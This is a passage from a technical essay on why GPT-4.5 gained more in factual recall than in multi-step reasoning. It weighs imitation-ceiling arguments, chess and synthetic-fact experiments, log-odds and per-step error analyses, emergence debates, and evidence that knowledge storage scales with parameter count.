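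The result caps reasoning only under certain conditions. It applies to answers picked in proportion to their probabilities, but a user can instead take the most probable answer every time. In the arithmetic example, the model that matches human writers would then be right 100% of the time instead of 80%. The result also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but in real text the context gives clues about the writer. A model continuing a page of careful number theory would have to match the people who write such pages, who make fewer multiplication mistakes than the average person. For a question unlike anything in the training text, there is no human distribution to copy, so the answer depends on how the model generalizes.

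The decomposition also doesn't specify how much computation a network must do to produce a perfect predictor's output. It specifies only what that output is.

### The AIME score and the missing working

A ceiling at human ability doesn't easily explain GPT-4.5's score of 36.7% on AIME. People who can solve nearly every problem have posted solutions to past exams on the web for years, so the text that follows a competition problem there is usually a correct solution. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore score close to 100%, even if it sampled its answers from the human distribution. GPT-4.5's errors come almost entirely from the divergence between its predictions and the human distribution, which training can reduce, rather than from the entropy of human text, which is fixed.

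Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that they put the ceiling at superhuman ability and never said GPT-4.5 had reached it, but then their argument doesn't explain why GPT-4.5 fell short. The milder version doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4.5's score of 36.7% is not near the top of the human range.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay offers a separate reason for the difference between breadth and depth. It roughly estimates that each token late in pretraining gives the model about 3 bits of new information. Reasoning training on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve gives at most one bit per attempt, for whether the answer was right or wrong, which is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less. The essay's best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow tasks in great depth, while pretraining teaches something about every subject people have written on.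 These figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn, and a fact about a celebrity counts the same as a method of proof. They help explain why reasoning training adds little breadth, but not why pretraining should add little depth.

On that argument, the limit is what human text shows rather than what people can do. People mostly publish the results of their thinking. A solution rarely includes the failed attempts, and a table of results rarely includes the calculations behind it. Since these documents leave out the working between the problem and the finished solution, a model gets the lowest loss on them by going straight to the solution. Writing out the full working first would make its predictions worse. Training a larger model on more text of this kind gives it more practice at guessing solutions and very little at producing the working.

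*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar position on the steps that models write out. If a chain of thought mainly imitates human working, its success depends on the quality, diversity and nature of the worked examples in the training data. A model might add three-digit numbers correctly by copying how those examples carry digits. On this account, it would probably fail at arithmetic in a radically different system of symbols, because it can't derive the rules from first principles.

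*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that simulating a human reasoning process can itself be valid reasoning and can yield new information. For example, someone who has only copied the procedure for long multiplication can still use it to find a product nobody has written down. Imitating steps would then limit a model's methods, but the model could still reach new answers by combining and repeating them. Silver and Sutton concede part of this when they say that a language model can, in principle, carry out any algorithm by adding tokens to its own context.

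The ability ceiling and the display ceiling lead to different expectations:

| Question | Ability ceiling | Display ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Where do gains in reasoning stop? | Near the level of the people who wrote the text | Lower, wherever writers leave out their working |
| Is 36.7% on AIME expected? | No, because many writers do far better | Yes |
| Would fuller working by the same writers help? | Not beyond their own level | Yes |
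| In which subjects is the lag greatest? | Those in which people themselves are weak | Those in which people omit the most steps |
| When does reasoning training help? | Mainly when a model is already close to human level | Well below human level too |

The results for o3-mini favor the display ceiling. Reasoning training raised a smaller model's AIME score to 87.3%, and most of that gain was within the range of scores that many people reach. The programming results also fit, but only loosely, because scores on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on the test setup. Code repositories store the finished fix but seldom the search for the bug, and GPT-4.5 closed less of the gap to o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified than on AIME or GPQA.

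Explanations other than the display ceiling could account for this evidence too. Reasoning training also gives a model more computing steps per answer, and it may bring out ability the model already had. A more precise test keeps compute fixed and changes the text, which researchers have done by adding worked reasoning to pretraining data.

### Prediction can demand more than authorship

The ability ceiling depends on the assumption that predicting a text takes no more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023) rejects this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, using the example of an imagined web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To write the line "3127, 53, 59", the writer picks 53 and 59 and multiplies them. A model predicting the line from left to right meets 3127 first and has to factor it. With primes hundreds of digits long, the writer could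 still multiply them easily, but no known practical method on an ordinary computer would let the model factor the product.

In less artificial cases, too, predicting text can be harder than writing it. Researchers write the results section of a scientific paper by reading the numbers off their instruments, whereas a model has to estimate them from the description of the method. A news story reports an event that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People can spend hours revising a passage, but GPT-4 has to predict each word in about 200 serial steps, one for each layer of the network, by Yudkowsky's estimate. Predicting human errors also takes skill, and an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make need not be prone to them herself.

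These examples show why the loss floor is not a ceiling on ability. Once the product is on the page, its factors are fixed apart from their order, so those tokens add almost nothing to the entropy of human text. A model's loss on them is almost entirely divergence, which a perfect predictor would not have. Such a predictor could factor numbers that no human can. The best possible model is limited to what people write down, but that includes a great deal they learned from instruments, from computers or by waiting to see what happened, and which none of them could have worked out from the preceding text.

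In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, several readers disputed its argument. One called the comparison between predicting text and being a human a type error, because brains also predict their sensory input and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky agreed that the human task, performed perfectly, is no easier, but said he had meant to answer only the claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also describes people as predictors in the same sense as language models.

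A more damaging objection is that the loss function defines an ideal, which is little guide to what an actual network will achieve. Another commenter saw no reason to think that existing architectures, with realistic sizes and amounts of data, could ever predict that well. Defenders of the ceiling can support this objection with arithmetic. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on deep reasoning, and that a model with the necessary ability would lower its loss on each of those tokens by 5. The average loss would fall by 0.0005. A tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level lowers it by about 0.05, a hundred times as much. The share of such tokens is invented, but if it is anywhere near that small, learning names, dates and turns of phrase can reduce the loss much more. The objective does reward reasoning deeper than the writers' own, but the reward may be so small that the effect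 at any affordable scale looks like a ceiling.

A model's answers may also not show how well it can predict. A model that could recognize its authors' mistakes would still reproduce them when asked to continue their text, because a correction would be a prediction error. One commenter, summarizing an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, added that small errors accumulate when a model writes at length. If it writes in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, it continues as though the statement were true, since chess books don't make that kind of mistake. Another commenter replied that a person who notices such a mistake goes back and fixes it, and that a model could do the same. But finished books contain few examples of people doing this, so the exchange gives some support to the view that human text limits the reasoning a model displays.

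Yudkowsky's argument, taken as a claim about perfect prediction, succeeds against the ability ceiling, but it is weaker against the display ceiling. Predicting a polished solution gives a network some incentive to do internally the working that the solution leaves out, but the argument doesn't establish how much of that working fits into a single forward pass.

### A model that beats its sources

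Chess provided a cleaner test, because players have ratings and a program can score every move. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site, using a pool of about a billion games from January to October 2023. Each network learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and was not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained three versions, limited to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

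They then varied the temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, a program picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Each version played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on the same scale. A version lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the version trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450. On the usual rating scale, a player with a 450-point lead is expected to score about 93% of the points in a match. The version trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Neither version beat the players it was trained on at a temperature of 1, as the theorem predicts. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't clearly beat them at any temperature.

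Lowering a model's sampling temperature improves its play when the people it learned from make different mistakes. Suppose that every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six poor moves, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these proportions also finds the best move 40% of the time. A model that always takes the most probable move finds it every time, as if the players had voted. But if half of the players choose the same poor move, that move becomes the most probable, and a low temperature makes play worse.

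Measurements of the games are consistent with this account. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 version's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, where it presumably avoided a blunder. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In common positions, stronger players choose from a narrower range of moves, so a vote has less random error to remove. They say a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. A simpler explanation also fits the ratings. All three versions ended up near 1500, which may be as well as a network of that size can play without seeing the board.

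Defenders of the imitation ceiling can accept all of this, because the networks improved only to roughly the level their sources would have reached without careless mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. The result also does not help explain GPT-4.5's mathematics score, which was below that of its best sources.

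In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways besides voting that a model can outperform its sources. They built a network of invented facts, gave parts of it to simulated experts, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote. Voting again worked well, and a model trained on 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right got more than 80% right. A model could also combine the knowledge of specialists. Its accuracy came close to 100% even when each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This resembles GPT-4.5's gains in factual recall, where the limit is the combined knowledge of all writers.

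Combining facts proved much harder. A model might learn a person's country of birth from one expert and that country's currency from another, then have to name the currency of the person's birthplace. No expert knew both facts. The billion-parameter model had learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rephrasing the training text in varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60%. In preliminary experiments, larger models did little better.

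The result counts against a strict ceiling, since the model answered some questions that none of its sources could. The model also showed, on a small scale, the contrast between broad knowledge and weak reasoning, and writing out steps removed much of the weakness. However, the text in these experiments was template sentences with invented names, so the percentages don't carry over to a model like GPT-4.5. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, where a model learns a skill that no source has. Silver and Sutton care about that case most.

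### Predictions for a larger pretraining run

Suppose a developer trained a successor to GPT-4.5 with ten times the compute and the same mixture of human text. If the ability ceiling were the only obstacle, the successor should be much better at mathematics, because GPT-4.5 was still far below the best mathematicians whose writing is in that text. Progress would flatten only as the model approached their level. On the milder version of the view, progress would slow gradually over the same range.

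If the reasoning shown in human text limits how well a model can reason, larger pretraining runs should keep raising SimpleQA scores but hardly change AIME scores without reasoning training. A large gain in multi-step reasoning from ordinary text would be strong evidence against this view. A similar gain after the developer added fully worked solutions to the training data would support it.

Silver and Sutton's point about data suggests such a run would be hard to carry out. If GPT-4.5 used 26 trillion tokens, as one outside guess suggests, the run would need about 82 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. Enlarging the model alone is a poor substitute for more data. In the corrected Chinchilla equation, the penalties for finite parameters and finite data are almost equal at the best split of compute between them, so even unlimited parameters would remove only about half of the remaining divergence.

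Developers can fill the gap with text written by models, but some of that text may come from models with reasoning training and may show steps that people leave out. The successor would then no longer be imitating human text alone. Results from models that have had reasoning training, including any mathematics they discovered in 2026, can't show whether the ceiling exists either, because both forms of it apply only to imitation. Settling the question would require a base model's scores and a description of its pretraining text, and companies seldom publish both.

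## The view that reasoning did not lag

Some people disagree with defenders of the imitation ceiling that GPT-4.5 reasoned poorly. They think it improved at reasoning about as much as should be expected from its extra compute, and that it looked weak only because people compared it with o1 and o3-mini, which had a different kind of training.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, took this position when GPT-4.5 came out. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* (2025) reports him explaining that OpenAI projects each new model's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 performed as well as a model of its size should. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4.5's benchmark gains were similar to those between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the projections, and Chen was promoting a new product, so the public scores are a better test.

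### The gains in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains on easy and hard tests. Epoch AI, in a comparison of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, notes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. A common remedy is to convert each score p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.20, and a rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. Exam designers often use log-odds because of a simple model of test-taking, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If that model holds, the same improvement in ability raises the log-odds by the same amount on an easy question as on a hard one. This is only roughly true of the score on a whole test, because its questions differ in difficulty.

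On AIME, the mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, or −2.28 in log-odds, and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, or −0.55, a gain of 1.73. The table gives the same calculation for other tests, including two from OpenAI's launch table. The score rose from 81.5% to 85.1% on MMMLU, a multilingual exam covering many subjects, and from 23.3% to 32.6% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs.

| Test | Percentage points gained | Log-odds gained | Share of failures removed |
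|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 50.0 | 2.21 | 69% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.4 | 1.73 | 30% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.3 | 0.99 | 39% |
| GPQA (science) | 17.8 | 0.77 | 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | 9.3 | 0.47 | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 7.3 | 0.32 | 11% |
| MMMLU (general exam) | 3.6 | 0.26 | 19% |

In log-odds, GPT-4.5 gained far more on the mathematics test than on SimpleQA, the test most people cite as evidence of the model's wider knowledge. Its gain on GPQA also looks larger after correcting for guessing. Since guessing scores 25%, a score of p means a model solved (p − 0.25)/0.75 of the questions. By that formula, GPT-4o solved 38% and GPT-4.5 solved 62%, a log-odds gain of 0.97, almost the same as on SimpleQA.

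The programming tests fit this view less well, since GPT-4.5 gained little on either by any measure. Gains on the factual tests also vary. The gain on PersonQA was larger than on AIME, while the gain on MMMLU, which also depends heavily on knowledge, was the smallest of all. Gains differ as much among knowledge tests as between knowledge and reasoning tests, so comparing one test of each kind can give almost any answer, depending on which tests are chosen.

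### Errors that compound over many steps

A second calculation gives a reason to expect low scores on AIME even from a model that is improving quickly. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps, that the model gets each step right with the same probability q, and that one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of solving the problem is then q²⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
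|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If each AIME problem takes 20 steps, the scores imply that GPT-4o made an error on 11.2% of steps, GPT-4.5 on 4.9% and o3-mini on 0.7%. The number of steps assumed hardly affects the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The error rate falls from 21% to 9.5% with 10 steps and from 4.6% to 2.0% with 50, so GPT-4.5 makes fewer than half as many errors per step in each case. A SimpleQA question is closer to a single step, and the share of questions without a correct answer fell by 39% from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. By this measure, reasoning in mathematics improved more than recall.

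The estimated gain is smaller for programming. If a SWE-bench Verified task also takes 20 steps, the error rate per step fell only from 5.7% for GPT-4o to 4.7% for GPT-4.5. By the same calculation, o3-mini makes about a seventh as many errors per step as GPT-4.5 on AIME 2024, so the advantage of reasoning training remains large.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same model around and ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level s. The answer is

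H = ln s / ln q

For s = 50% and a high q, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can manage. Raising q from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps. A test made of short questions would show the same small gain in both cases. Applying the formula to the AIME figures gives 6 steps for GPT-4o, 14 for GPT-4.5 and about 100 for o3-mini.

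Sinha and colleagues then tested whether larger models can carry out longer tasks. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the whole plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan. The researchers ran 100 sequences of these turns on Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion. All the models had to answer without writing out steps.

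All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although each family had at most four sizes, too few to fit a scaling law. Taking a majority vote over many answers from a 12-billion-parameter model helped only slightly, so larger models seem to do more than average out random errors. This supports the view that scale improves multi-step work, even where extra knowledge does not help.

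The experiment also undermines the assumption of a constant error rate. The best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A steady error rate of 4.5% would produce that result, but the model had started out almost perfect, so its errors must have become more frequent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of each model's earlier turns. The more they planted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

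Qwen3 models with reasoning training didn't have this weakness. Reasoning training also greatly increased the number of additions a model could make within one answer. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Larger models made fewer mistakes, while reasoning training also stopped earlier mistakes from causing new ones. But adding numbers from a list is much simpler than solving an AIME problem, where the model must also find the plan. If GPT-4.5 failed mostly because it never found the right idea, an error rate per step doesn't describe its failures well.

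### Whether the metric creates abrupt gains

The table of 20-step problems also suggests how steady progress can look sudden. As a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 90%, its score stays low, but over the next few points the score rises sharply. Researchers had noticed such jumps in many tasks and called them emergent abilities, meaning ones that small models lack, that large models have, and that nobody could have predicted from the small models.

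Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model must get L tokens right to earn any credit, its accuracy is roughly its accuracy per token raised to the power L. They tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were four or five digits long, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that had to be changed to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified in BIG-bench.

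The argument can work well for an older result. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, recount that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If a correct answer requires three correct digits, accuracy per digit was about 22%, 43% and 93%. The second model was about twice the size of the first, and the third was 13 times the size of the second. Accuracy per digit therefore rose more per doubling in size between the first two models than between the last two, so the apparent leap at the largest size disappears.

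Berti and colleagues nevertheless criticize Schaeffer and colleagues. They point out that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to grade arithmetic, because someone who gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They add that the plot meant to show accuracy improving smoothly has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10% to 100% look modest.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on two multiple-choice exams during pretraining with three measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. All three stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then improved. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of small networks that differed only in their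 random starting point. On addition problems longer than those in training, the copies split into one group that did well and another that did badly, even on a continuous score. Berti and colleagues explain that the chance of landing in the better group rises gradually with size, so a curve drawn from one run at each size can look smooth or abrupt by luck.

By contrast, a survey described by Berti and colleagues compared thousands of models on twelve public benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. Progress was gradual but uneven, and scores on the hardest mathematics benchmark declined beyond about 84 billion parameters. The models came from many developers with different data and training, so the decline may have little to do with size.

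The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed no more than that. Even this limited claim means that GPT-4.5's low AIME score doesn't show that progress in reasoning has stalled.

The low score still matters, though, because someone who needs a correct solution gets little benefit from one in which 95% of the steps are right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

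### The trend from the Llama 3 models

None of these calculations shows how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from its compute. Chow and Gross-Whitaker tried to estimate this from eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. They assumed that Meta's methods changed little in that time, so that differences in the models' scores mainly reflected compute. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores and used it to predict scores at GPT-4.5's estimated 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4.5's actual scores matched or exceeded the predictions.

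Chow and Gross-Whitaker's second method starts from GPT-4 and adds the gains that the curve predicts for the increase in compute since then. Compute had grown tenfold, and developers had also learned to use it more efficiently, which they assumed was a fourfold improvement per year. Over two years, that makes an effective increase of 10 × 4², or 160 times. The results were very similar to those of the first method.

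Both methods extrapolate well beyond the data. The largest Llama model took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and GPT-4.5 is estimated to have taken more than six times as many. That estimate is uncertain, and a higher one would raise the scores the trend predicts for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's data and post-training also differed from Meta's, and these differences could have raised GPT-4.5's scores to the trend even if its extra compute had helped less than expected.

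A more basic problem is that a model can be on trend and still lag in reasoning. If reasoning scores also rise slowly with pretraining compute in the Llama models, GPT-4.5 could match the curve exactly while improving more in knowledge than in reasoning. The extrapolation is evidence against the claim that pretraining suddenly stopped working, but it provides little evidence about whether pretraining favors knowledge.

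OpenAI's later choices don't settle the matter either. According to Epoch AI, money shifted towards post-training because it brought very large returns while using only a small part of training compute. A developer would make that shift even if larger pretraining runs were improving models as much as ever.

### The missing baseline

Like the raw scores, the gains in log-odds and in accuracy per step include the effects of any changes in data and post-training between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Some of the 1.73 gain in log-odds on AIME may therefore come from post-training aimed at problems like these, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

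The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, would be a more natural starting point, but Epoch AI could not obtain scores for it on GPQA's hardest subset or on Epoch AI's own mock AIME. Epoch AI instead used a June 2023 update for the science questions and a much revised April 2024 version for the mathematics.

Even a perfect set of GPT-4 scores would not separate the effect of compute from that of everything else that changed in two years. Chow and Gross-Whitaker's own assumptions imply a 160-fold effective increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold increase in actual compute makes up 45% of that (ln 10 / ln 160), and better methods would account for the rest. One reader of their article similarly objected that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the popular tests, so only the base models would allow a proper comparison.

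### Thirty problems and the choice of scale

The 2024 AIME had only 30 problems across its two papers, so one more correct answer from GPT-4o would have cut GPT-4.5's gain from 1.73 to 1.39.

If the 30 problems are a random sample of possible ones and the two models' results are independent, the 95% range for the gain is about 0.3 to 3.2. For SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, it is 0.9 to 1.1. The mathematics gain could be several times larger than the factual one or only a third of it. The true range is probably narrower, because both models faced the same problems, but calculating it would require each model's results on every problem. Averaging over repeated attempts doesn't remove this uncertainty. In the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that margins of error based on repeated attempts can be too small for very short tests, because they ignore differences between problems.

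The choice of scale affects the comparison as much as chance does. AIME gained more than SimpleQA in log-odds, but SimpleQA gained more by the share of GPT-4o's failures that GPT-4.5 removed, which was 39% on SimpleQA and 30% on AIME (last column of the first table). Neither scale is wrong. Both AIME scores are lower than both SimpleQA scores, so a scale favors mathematics if it stretches differences among low scores and facts if it stretches differences among high scores.

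Some pairs of tests avoid this difficulty. The PersonQA score rose from 28% to 78%, a range that includes the whole rise on GPQA (from 53.6% to 71.4%) and on SWE-bench Verified (from 30.7% to 38.0%). PersonQA therefore gained more than either on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. GPT-4o may have declined about a fifth of the PersonQA questions. Counting only those it attempted would raise its score to just 35%, so the comparison with GPQA would still hold. AIME likewise gained more than SWE-Lancer on every such scale. The scores thus support a lag in programming fairly well, but they support neither side on mathematics.

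### A cleaner comparison

A better experiment would use base models from one developer, trained on the same mixture of text with the same methods, differing only in compute. Four or five sizes would show the shape of the curve, and several runs at the smaller sizes would show how much depends on the random starting point. A run like GPT-4.5's is too expensive to repeat, but a developer could repeat one a thousandth of the size.

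To test this view, researchers would need several hundred new problems, written after the training data cutoff, and as many factual questions. They should choose both sets so that the smallest model gets the same share right, say 20%. Whichever score is higher for a larger model then shows the larger gain on any scale. Every model should get the same worked examples in its prompt, so that even a base model writes out its steps, and the researchers should record the probability of each correct step as well as the final answer. If per-step accuracy rose steadily but the models still solved few problems, compounding errors would explain the low scores. If per-step accuracy stayed flat while factual recall kept improving, reasoning would be lagging behind.

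## The view that facts need parameters and reasoning needs suitable text

Another explanation is that GPT-4.5's reasoning did lag, because of what OpenAI added to the run. A model stores facts in its parameters, so a larger model can hold more of them. On this view, reasoning depends much more on whether the training text shows how to work through problems. A run that mostly adds parameters and general text would then improve factual recall a lot but reasoning only a little, and a different mixture of text would change the result.

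OpenAI has not confirmed GPT-4.5's parameter count or data size, or described its training text, so the evidence on this view comes from other models, most of them much smaller. One outside guess, that GPT-4.5 had five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data, fits the view well.

### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a network can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A program turned these details into short biographies, and the researchers trained small networks on nothing else. Because the details were random, a network could reproduce them reliably only by storing them.

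A detail chosen from D equally likely options carries log₂ D bits of information. If a network gives the true option a probability p, it has learned

log₂ D + log₂ p

of those bits. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date carries 16 bits. A network that considers all dates equally likely has learned none of them, and one that gives the true date a probability of one half has learned 15. All six details together carry 47.6 bits per person.

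The best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth or width. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. That is enough for the details of about 290 million of these people, not counting the bits needed to store their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it is also more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

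To reach 2 bits per parameter, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times during training. These exposures can come from different sentences in a single pass through the data, as with the capital of the United States. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, which would halve the number of people in the example.

Irrelevant text reduced the amount of knowledge stored much further. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures. At 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced stored knowledge by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, shrank the reduction at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

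These results make it unlikely that GPT-4.5 missed facts because it had too few parameters to store them. If it used 1.4 trillion parameters per token, as the same outside guess implies, it could in principle hold 2.8 trillion bits, or 200 times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. It still failed on more than a third of SimpleQA questions. Recall must therefore depend on how often the training text states a fact as well as on the number of parameters.

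### Rare facts and the floor under errors

Pretraining favors common facts because learning them lowers the average loss more. Knowing a 16-bit birth date lowers a model's loss by about 11 nats each time the date appears. Over 26 trillion tokens, knowing a date that appears 1,000 times lowers the average loss by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and knowing one that appears ten times lowers it by a hundredth of that. The two dates take up about the same space in the network. A model with limited space or training time does better to store the common date first, while a larger model can also store rarer ones.

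Kandpal and colleagues found this pattern in 2022. In one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of model size, as Li (2026) recounts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses a single S-shaped curve to relate model size and frequency to how well models recall scholarly references. At the bottom of the curve models invent references, in the middle their recall improves steadily, and at the top it levels off. Larger models mainly extend good recall to less cited topics. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation among 16 models, so other factors also affect recall substantially.

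A fact itself has to appear often enough in the training text, and the fame of its subject helps little. Li found that models gave the right name for well-known institutions and places (those with Wikipedia pages in at least 16 languages) 73% of the time, but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Nearly every text about a famous bridge repeats its name, but few include the year it opened.

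Some facts are too rare for any model to learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

The proof builds on an old statistical result that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. A text in which many birthdays appear only once must therefore leave out many others. A base model whose probabilities match its data will still produce dates for the people whose birthdays are missing, and most of those dates will be wrong.

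Training on more text can lower this floor, but adding parameters can't. A model can also avoid these errors by declining to answer, but GPT-4.5 declined only 0.4% of SimpleQA questions. The floor can't be calculated for SimpleQA because its questions are not a random sample of facts and nobody outside OpenAI can count how often each answer appears in the training text.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

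If storing facts takes parameters, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. Li tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many of them about founding years or the work of little-known computer scientists. An automatic check later removed 89 faulty or ambiguous questions. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points.

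Li also estimated how much scores had improved over time among models of the same size, and did the same for results developers had published on other tests. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams covering many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is harder and requires more reasoning.

| Test | Models | Variation in scores explained by size | Gain per month at a fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
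| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| GPQA | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |

A model released in 2026 was hardly better at recalling obscure facts than one of the same size released two years earlier, but it did far better on difficult science questions. This is among the best evidence that recall and reasoning depend on different things. Developers improved reasoning without adding parameters but found no comparable way to improve recall.

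The table can't show how much of the improvement on GPQA came from better pretraining text, because reasoning training also became more common during these years. Li sorted questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped those that a weaker model got right and a stronger one missed. This exaggerates the link between knowledge and model size. SimpleQA does not have this problem and shows nearly the same pattern, but only ten models had published scores on it.

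The method gives very rough estimates for commercial models. Li puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters in version 4.5 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer model declining more questions. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gives a model fragments of popular texts instead of questions and checks how well it predicts what follows, which yields a lower bound on its size. By this measure, some developers have made their models much larger from one generation to the next, while others seem to keep to a strict size limit.

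*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) challenges the idea that models miss rare facts because they lack the capacity to store them. Frontier models had encoded facts from the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from the most viewed fifth, but they were less able to recall the rare facts directly. Extra parameters may therefore help the largest models partly by making stored facts easier to retrieve.

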